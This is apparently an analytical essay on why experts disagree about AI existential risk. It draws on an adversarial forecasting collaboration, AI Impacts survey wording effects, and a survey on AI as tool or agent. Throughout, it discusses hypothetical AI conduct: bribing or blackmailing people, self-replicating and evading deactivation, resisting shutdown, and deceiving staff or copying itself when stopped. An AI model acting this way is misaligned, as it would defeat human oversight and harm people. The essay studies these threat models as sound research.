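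They also expected robotics to lag behind. Some cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is often harder to build a machine that can handle everyday objects than one that can play chess. They thought AI would have trouble gaining control of physical resources without capable bodies. Quentin, a concerned participant, replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do much of what it needed through computer systems. Two sceptics also said that AI might learn only so much from text, and that they would change their view of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people do.

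Even a very capable system might not be widely used if it costs too much or people decide against it. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

Finally, some sceptics thought AI would remain a tool with effects like the internet's. Eve wrote that language models are "models of language, not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis". Others expected AI to act more like an agent but thought that people or other AI systems would control it, or that it would learn human values from human data.

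None of these reasons depends on what "powerful" means. The long tail comes closest, since someone could say that an AI that still needs human help is not truly intelligent. But if both groups stopped using the word "intelligent", they would still disagree about whether the leftover tasks were important enough to keep humans in charge.

The groups also disagreed about how quickly AI would affect the economy. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest probability from any sceptic was 11.2%, below the lowest from any concerned participant, 15%. Agreeing on growth wouldn't have settled the argument about risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect.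 Those who thought it would lower the risk often reasoned that an economy can only grow that fast if people have learned to control very capable AI.

### What counts as a disaster

The gap depended much more on how the outcome was defined than on how AI was defined. The table gives the median estimates for four outcomes and the gaps calculated from them.

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Gap as a ratio |
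|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of a group of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the same group over the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

The group of bad outcomes includes extinction, a fall in population of more than half, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. Participants gave these estimates in answer to separate questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

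Broadening the definition from existential catastrophe by 2100 to any of the bad outcomes by then cuts the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about 167 to 4.6, but widens the gap from 19.9 to 27.4 percentage points. Different meanings of "doom" could therefore explain some apparent disagreements about AI risk.

However, both groups answered the same question in each row of the table, so the gaps between them reflect different expectations. The sceptics thought that AI might well cause a disaster, but that humanity would almost certainly survive and recover. Dividing the first row by the third suggests that they expected about one in 60 such disasters to be existential, while the concerned participants expected more than half to be.

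The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap between the two groups' estimates. Even when the question required the death of 60% of people, the concerned participants' estimate was 32 times as high as the sceptics'.

Participants also gave separate probabilities for three ways AI might cause extinction by 2100. For AI causing it intentionally, the concerned participants' median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a factor of 600. For AI causing it unintentionally, the medians were 3% and 0.01%, a factor of 300. For people misusing AI to cause it, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17. Misuse was the least likely route for the concerned participants and the most likely for the sceptics. Destroying humanity by misusing AI would also require a very capable system, so doubts about capability alone would not explain why the groups differed so much less on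 misuse. They seem to have disagreed more about how AI would behave than about what it would be able to do.

Their arguments support this reading. Gus, a sceptic, thought a superintelligent AI could have any number of aims, from benevolence to hatred, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%. Concerned participants replied that an AI might kill people without hating them, either because they threatened its control of resources or by using up the resources they needed to live.

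The groups nearly agreed about the total risk over the next thousand years but disagreed about when the disaster would come. The concerned participants gave 35% for the years before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the period to 3023. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. The sceptics' figures add up to 39.6%, but their answer for the whole thousand years implies 30%. These figures are medians, which don't have to add up, so the totals are only rough. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts that far ahead, either.

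Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence for the third explanation, that the groups had different long-term expectations. The word "sceptic" is also a little misleading, because several sceptics thought the risk was far too high to accept. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Looking for evidence that would settle it

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events before 2030 should narrow their disagreement. Organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. They developed four in more depth, for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe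 would have to be if the event did not happen.

The collaboration used two measures of a crux question. The value of information is how much one person's estimate would change, on average, if they learned the answer. The value of discrimination is how much less two people would disagree, on average, if both learned the answer. It is negative if they would disagree more.

The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. This question, in its ten-minute or one-hour form, was the most useful one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate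 the measure with one pair, Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Existential catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Existential catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The calculation needs a single probability for the event, even though Blake and Yael give different ones. It uses the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

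1. Blake's odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.176. Yael's are 0.315 ÷ 0.685, or about 0.460.
2. The square root of their product is about 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%.
3. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

The expected gap therefore falls by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly different figure, 21.48 points, which they describe as a 5.35% reduction. The difference arises because they measure disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure of how far apart two probability forecasts are, and not with simple subtraction. Their version adds up what each person would gain in forecasting score by switching to the other's view if the other were right. For two probabilities p and q, this works out as:

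disagreement = (p − q) × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))]

For Blake and Yael, this falls from about 1.135 to an expected 1.074. That 5.3% drop matches the published percentage apart from rounding. The 21.48 figure appears to come from reducing the original 22.7 points by that percentage. The logarithmic measure has the advantage of registering changes among very small probabilities, such as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

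Even the one-point fall in the expected gap depends on using a probability for the event between Yael's 31.5% and Blake's lower figure. With Yael's probability, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. Yael cannot expect the answer to lower Yael's own estimate on average, because the chance of a rise to 30.5% exactly balances the chance of a fall to 19.4%.

For the groups as a whole, most of the expected narrowing would come from evaluators not finding these abilities, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 22.78%. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic would move from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that discovery only a 1% chance. Neither result would bring the groups together at a middle figure.

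Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the short-term events they examined explain little of the disagreement. They acknowledge that better questions may exist. Also, nobody forecast how their estimates would change if several surprises happened at once.

Progress in what AI could do was a poor crux. The two groups gave similar odds on advances in coding. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave 10%. Learning the answer to either question would not have changed the median sceptic's risk estimate, and neither would learning whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps on its own. If the sceptics' low estimates had rested on doubts that AI could become intelligent, evidence of greater intelligence should have worried them more.

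Later evaluations bear on the question about self-replication but haven't settled it. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that several of the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. The institute's benchmark, RepliBench, tests component tasks, not the whole process. The institute argues that a model that cannot do all these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but does not claim that a model that passes them all could. The report's RepliBench results are from the third quarter of 2025, so they don't show the most that models can do in 2026.

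### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues offer observations on the fourth explanation but do not test it. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Many sceptics thought it extraordinary to predict the end of a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while many concerned participants thought it extraordinary to expect humans to survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

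Teshi, a concerned participant, pointed out that the groups also set up their calculations differently. Sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of everything that had to happen for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to multiply the probabilities of everything that had to happen for it to survive. As an invented example, suppose three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met. If extinction requires all three, its probability is 12.5%. If survival requires all three, the probability of extinction is 87.5%. Two people could therefore give every condition the same probability and define every word the same way, yet differ by 75 percentage points.

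The concerned participants often started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The definition of intelligence could matter to this argument, because Legg and Hutter's definition includes some ability to get one's way, while a definition based on cognitive performance does not.

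However, the sceptics' replies were mainly about motives. Blake asked who would want to eradicate cockroaches from every inch of the earth, and whether any society had ever tried. Flint asked why an AI would bother to kill people who were irrelevant to it. Xander, a concerned participant, answered that an AI would want the resources people use. This dispute would continue even if everyone adopted the same definition of intelligence, because it is about what an AI would want.

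The groups also trusted different people. For each group, the most informative event before 2030 would be people like themselves changing their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said their risk estimates had halved, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. On average, learning whether this had happened would push the groups further apart. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, and if they didn't, the concerned participants would become more worried. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he was not sure why a change in their views should.

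Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that AI-related knowledge, professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute to such differences, but the study could not separate their effects.

### Where vague words caused trouble

Some participants did complain about language. When Stella, a concerned participant, summarised the case for low risk, she wrote that the arguments for AI risk use "vague, ambiguous concepts (like 'intelligence')" and that long chains of such reasoning are often wrong. A sceptic can distrust an argument because its key term is vague without having a rival definition, so this complaint doesn't show that the two groups define intelligence differently.

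The word "sentience" may also have caused confusion. Gus thought that extinction would require sentient AI and doubted that larger versions of existing models would become sentient. He added that "you might just call it independent agency", but someone who takes sentience to mean the capacity for feelings could think he was talking about consciousness. In terms of agency, his claim was that current systems match patterns and that developers will need new ideas to make them act independently. Ume, a concerned participant, thought that clever combinations of existing methods would be enough, without a fundamental breakthrough, if computing power kept growing. Gus and Ume would therefore still disagree about how to build AI that acts independently, even if they avoided the word "sentience".

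Vague wording caused more trouble in the crux questions. Wesley, a concerned participant, said that the forecast about self-replication "varies massively" with what it takes to "resist shutdown". One person might count a program that keeps running from a backup copy, while another might require it to outwit the government trying to switch it off. James noted that a system might meet all three criteria only barely. A related question asked whether researchers would show AI models pursuing instrumental goals in several domains. Wesley called a forecast on it "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who was judging.

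Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, suggested how this could affect the two groups differently. When asked what they would think if an AI resisted shutdown, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming case, while someone who doesn't may imagine one that only technically meets the criteria. They would then be forecasting different events. This could make a crux look weaker or stronger than it is, but it can't explain the gap in the main risk estimates, because everyone gave those under a detailed definition of existential catastrophe.

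The answers about cruxes were also unstable. One question was about two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe, if those events happened, was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Even the main risk estimate could change from one question to the next. In the data published with the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, Yael's estimate was 22.9% alongside the question about self-replication and 17.5% alongside one about robotics. That 5.4-point difference is several times as large as the narrowing the best crux could be expected to produce.

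The study had only 22 participants, so many of the rankings of cruxes could be due to chance. The organisers also chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided AI researchers are in general. Most of the sceptics were skilled generalist forecasters and the concerned participants came largely from the professional circles around AI safety, so the groups differed in more than their views on AI. The study can show why these people disagreed despite sharing definitions, but others who are sceptical or concerned may have different reasons.

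## The AI Impacts surveys and the effect of wording

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration both relied on small groups of AI specialists. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked similar questions of thousands of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It also gives randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions. Because the groups differ only by chance, any large difference between their answers comes from the wording.

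The first wave, in 2016, had 352 respondents, and the second, in 2022, had 738. The largest wave was in October 2023, when Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they could reach by email. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest wave. Its answers date from December 2024, before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 10% of the recipients responded. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main results.

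### Two definitions of human-level AI

The survey uses two definitions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also concern what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them.

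Respondents in every wave have put full automation more than fifty years later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later. The table gives the year in which the average of respondents' probabilities reaches 50%.

| Wave | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
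|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap is so large, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

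The labels may also affect people's answers. "Machine intelligence" might make people think of mental work, while "labor" might make them think of physical work, such as surgery and construction. The survey did not test this, but the phrase "transformative AI" may have had a similar effect in the tournament's follow-up survey.

Some of the gap could come from how the researchers combine the answers. They fit a curve to each person's forecasts and then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats both steps as matters of judgement.

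When people answer "never", the researchers record the answer as 100 million years. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of respondents think full automation will never happen. The other 70% must then give an average probability of 71% before the overall average reaches 50%, but only 14% before it reaches 10%. "Never" answers therefore delay the 50% date much more than the 10% date. The 2023 forecasts fit this pattern, with the two definitions 69 years apart at 50% but only ten years apart at 10% (2027 and 2037). Such answers would help explain the gap if more people answer "never" about occupations than about tasks.

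Forecasts also change with how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents were given certain years and estimated the probability of a milestone by each one. The other half were given certain probabilities and estimated the year by which the milestone would reach each one. In 2023, the first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. So we can't assume that the difference in meaning between the two definitions explains the whole 69-year gap.

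A person could correctly cite the latest wave as saying that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042, or that they expect it in 2098. A difference of decades between two people's timelines is therefore weak evidence that they disagree, unless they answered the same question in the same format. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters did answer the same question in the same format, so their 14-year difference over "advanced AI" is better evidence of disagreement than the 56-year gap between the survey's two dates.

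Differences in survey questions have made groups of experts seem to disagree more than they did. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) compares two earlier surveys. In one, by Müller and Bostrom, the largest group was 72 people at an AGI conference, who might be expected to predict that AGI would arrive early. In the other, Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive, and offered only four answers: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. If we assume that Etzioni's respondents chose the period in which they thought high-level machine intelligence would become 90% likely, the results of the two surveys look similar.

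### Four ways of asking about extinction

Wording has a much smaller effect on the survey's risk estimates. Everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run impacts, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The second was one of three direct questions, which Grace and colleagues assigned at random.

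| Outcome in the question (2023) | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" impact, as one of five | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

In its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts cites the similarity of these medians as evidence that the result is robust. But the median answer to the last question was twice as high as the median answer to the second. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction.

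That doubling reflects a small difference in answers. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. Here the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, and with groups of 1,321 and 661 people, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

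The same caution applies to the latest wave, in which researchers became somewhat more worried but not twice as worried, even though the median doubled. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three direct questions, the share answering 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%.

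### Which outcome people have in mind

All three direct questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so two researchers who give the same answer may expect different outcomes. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction alone by 2100. Researchers who answer 5% to AI Impacts' broader question may be no more worried than those experts.

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano avoided this problem by giving separate probabilities for an AI takeover, for the death of most people and for humanity ruining its future. These outcomes overlap, but none guarantees all the others. AI could take over and leave most people alive. People could use AI-designed weapons to kill most of humanity without an AI takeover. Humanity might also ruin its future without either happening. Someone with a list like this could give several answers to "what is your p(doom)?"

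News reports often lose these distinctions. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Although the headline is about extinction, the quotation is about loss of control, which is closest to the first item on his 2023 list.

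Answers also depend on whether a survey asks researchers for a probability or for their main concern. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

### Wording compared with differences between people

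Answers to the same question differ far more than the medians for different wordings do. On the general extinction question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The lower half of respondents can't have averaged more than 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4%. The two averages therefore differ by at least 22 percentage points, or a factor of more than five. The medians for the four wordings differ by at most 5 points, or a factor of two.

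Wording could still affect worried and unworried researchers differently. The question with five impacts had the same median as the general extinction question but a lower mean, 9%. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the highest answers without changing the median. That would make researchers seem to agree more than they do when asked directly. Even so, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, while 42% gave them less than 5%.

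In 2023, 11% of the researchers surveyed said that concerns about future AI risks were "almost entirely" due to misunderstandings of AI research, and another 44% said "to a large extent". But people can misunderstand AI research without using "intelligence" in a different sense. And the respondents, who presumably understand the research better than most people, were deeply divided themselves.

### Do earlier timelines go with higher risk estimates?

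If timelines explain the disagreement about risk, researchers who expect human-level AI sooner should give higher risk estimates. Grace and colleagues do not report whether they do, although anyone could check using the public anonymised answers. Their paper contains only indirect evidence on this, which is mixed.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. Their median answer to the direct extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. This fits the timelines explanation, but on the question with five impacts, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region. The groups may also differ in many ways besides their timelines.

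Changes over time don't show a consistent link either. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact fell from 14% to 9%. In the next wave, the date moved another five years earlier, and the estimates on the direct questions rose slightly.

The 100-year deadline lowered the share of researchers answering 10% or more only from 47% to 41%. If they thought the danger would begin only with full automation, which they expected around 2116, a deadline in 2123 should have removed much of the risk. Either they expect the danger to begin much earlier, or they don't base their risk estimates on these dates.

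Superintelligence might not follow soon after high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance after 30 years. Researchers who agree on when machines will match people could therefore disagree by decades about when machines will far surpass people.

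Agency is another possible source of the disagreement. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance, and opinions on it varied widely. Respondents disagreed less about the difficulty of alignment. After reading a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 57% called the problem harder than others in AI. The paper doesn't report whether respondents who held either belief gave higher risk estimates. Field's smaller survey, covered in the next section, looks more closely at whether experts see AI as a tool or an agent.

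### How far to trust the answers

With response rates of 10% to 17% since 2022, the surveys might attract mainly people who are already worried about AI. This self-selection may have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median answer to an adapted version of the general extinction question was in the 40–60% range, compared with AI Impacts' 5%. The change in wording could also explain some of the difference, as could the timing, since the event took place more than two years later.

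Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying people $50 to take part. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people working in industry were also underrepresented, but neither characteristic made much difference to risk estimates. These checks are reassuring about who responded, but they don't measure what nonrespondents think. Portfolio adds that the latest wave probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its sample from. Low response could make the typical estimate too high or too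 low, but it can't explain why randomly assigned groups of respondents answer differently.

Anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards whatever numbers a question suggests, is harder to rule out. In the tournament organisers' survey, the public gave far lower estimates when answering in odds. None of AI Impacts' four wordings offers examples of very small odds, so the similarity of their medians doesn't show that researchers are immune to anchoring. Grace and colleagues note that researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk gave higher estimates than those who had thought little (medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction questions), whereas one might expect experience with small probabilities to lower estimates. But people may think about the subject because they already worry about it.

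One comparison in the paper's appendix probably contains an error. According to the appendix, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the issue, and 34% of those who had thought little, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The figure for all respondents is 38%, so if those numbers were right, only about 3% of the remaining respondents could have given it 10% or more, which seems very unlikely.

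Some answers are also more stable than others. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, while the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts of distant and abstract milestones seem to be less stable, though they also have more room to move. The median for "extremely bad" impacts was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but this doesn't show that individuals have stable opinions, because each wave surveyed a new sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked the same question but used the term "human-level machine intelligence"; its median was 2%.

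These estimates may also not mean much. AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and the tournament's AI experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Grace and colleagues accept that large effects of wording count against the accuracy of the forecasts. Inaccurate estimates can still show why people disagree, provided they express real opinions. But the median respondent was expected to spend about 16 minutes on the whole survey, and some respondents may have made up a number on the spot. If so, part of the wide spread in answers to the same question is noise, which neither definitions nor substantive disagreement would explain. Asking the same researchers again a few weeks later would show how much of the spread is noise.

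## A survey of 111 experts on tools and agents

The AI Impacts surveys show that researchers disagree about whether AI systems will seek power, but they don't show whether this explains the researchers' different risk estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement about risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

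Field asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Despite its title, the paper reports no p(doom) estimates from them. Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 interviews with Vael Gates, which Field picked out with a language model. "Concern" in this survey therefore means agreeing or disagreeing with statements about risk, and two people who both think the risk is overstated might put it at 0.1% and 5%.

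Field gave every respondent the same definition of AGI: AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists, and may have other advanced abilities. This standard is higher than human level, but only for research, and it doesn't require the system to have goals.

Only two of the nine statements use the term "AGI", and one of them says that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Overall, 42% of respondents agreed with it, and the average rating was 1.86 among safety researchers and 3.18 among academics. So even with a shared definition, the groups disagreed about timelines, or about how near AGI must be to matter. Several other statements refer only to "future AIs", "advanced AI" or "our AIs", and respondents may have pictured different systems.

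### The two outlooks

Field found that experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". The other outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is the belief that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

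| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
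| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The outlooks overlap. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, one from each outlook. The statements are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Field looked for links between statements and did not sort the respondents into groups, so the paper does not report how many people hold each outlook. The same links could appear if respondents differed only in how worried they were.

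Safety researchers and academics differ surprisingly little on the statements about goals and drives. Their averages are 0.52 points apart on whether AIs will be tools and 0.36 apart on self-preservation, compared with 1.64 on whether people can always turn AIs off. But all the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. If one of the seven had moved from one end of the scale to the other, the group's average would have changed by 0.57, more than the difference on the tool statement.

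Respondents also said when they thought people should build AGI. Those who wanted it built soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8. Field calls these preferences "timelines", but they are not forecasts, since someone could expect AGI next year and want nobody to build it.

### Does ignorance lower concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four AI safety terms and four machine learning terms. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that some sub-goals, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little.

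The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with these terms. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance.

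Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, much of the dispute could disappear if people read the same work. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would also produce a correlation between knowing the literature and being concerned.

The safety researchers also account for some of the difference, since they know the vocabulary and are worried. The seven of them averaged 1.29, so none can have agreed that people can always turn AIs off. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out raises the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still only about half of 41%, so they probably don't explain the whole difference.

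The more concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. This is awkward for anyone who blames scepticism on ignorance, since a sceptic could use the same reasoning to say that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. The correlations can't establish either explanation.

Knowing the term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. Of the experts, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or barely knew it, so at least 14% must have accepted something close to the idea while knowing little or nothing about the term.

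*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* offers another explanation. It argues that most machine learning researchers assume things will be fine and see no need to change anything without overwhelming evidence to the contrary, even though they have no confident belief that AGI will go well or is far away. Someone with that attitude would have little reason to worry or to learn the vocabulary. On this account, the two sides disagree about who has to prove their case, as the concerned participants and sceptics did in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

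Field included a small experiment, which can separate these explanations better than a correlation can. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the passages were warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people are less concerned because they know less, since only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes.

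Gates interviewed 97 researchers in early 2022, giving them a longer introduction, and asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 whose views the analysts could classify, 55 called the argument valid at some point, and 30 of those had never heard of AI alignment. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument.

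Many researchers accepted the argument as soon as they heard it, and many others still rejected it after a conversation about it. Ignorance may explain why some people aren't worried, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who replied to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They were not asked whether they had become more or less worried.

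### A definition or a forecast?

Field concludes that some disagreements about AI safety come from differences in how experts conceive of AI. Field did not ask the experts to define AI, so the survey can't show whether their definitions differ. Some may use "AI" for a kind of tool and others for a kind of agent, but the same answers could come from people who share a definition and expect developers to build different things.

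Chalmers's test can help here if we ban the words "tool", "agent", "goal" and "drive". "Goal" is a particular problem because the statement about tools refers to AIs' *own* goals. One person might say that a chess program has the goal of winning, while another says that the goal belongs to the programmers. Both people expect the program to play the same moves, so their dispute is verbal.

The argument from instrumental convergence applies whether an AI's goal is its own or assigned by people. If a company tells an AI system to keep a factory running, the system can't do so once someone has switched it off, so preventing the shutdown would help it complete the task. A respondent could therefore agree that AIs will have no goals of their own, because people will assign their goals, and still expect an AI to resist being switched off.

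Without the banned words, the two sides could ask about a particular case. Suppose a company has a system that meets Field's definition of AGI and gives it a research project lasting several months:

- Will the system take important steps that nobody has approved?
- If staff try to stop it halfway through, will it deceive them or copy itself elsewhere?
- If it does, will they still manage to stop it?

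People who answer these questions differently expect different events, whatever they call the system.

Field's statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" comes close to the last question. It contains none of the banned words, yet it divides safety researchers from academics about three times as much as the statement about tools does. If the two groups were mainly arguing about what "tool" and "goal" mean, we would expect the statement about tools to divide them more. With only about seven safety researchers, this is at best weak evidence that the groups disagree about what will happen.

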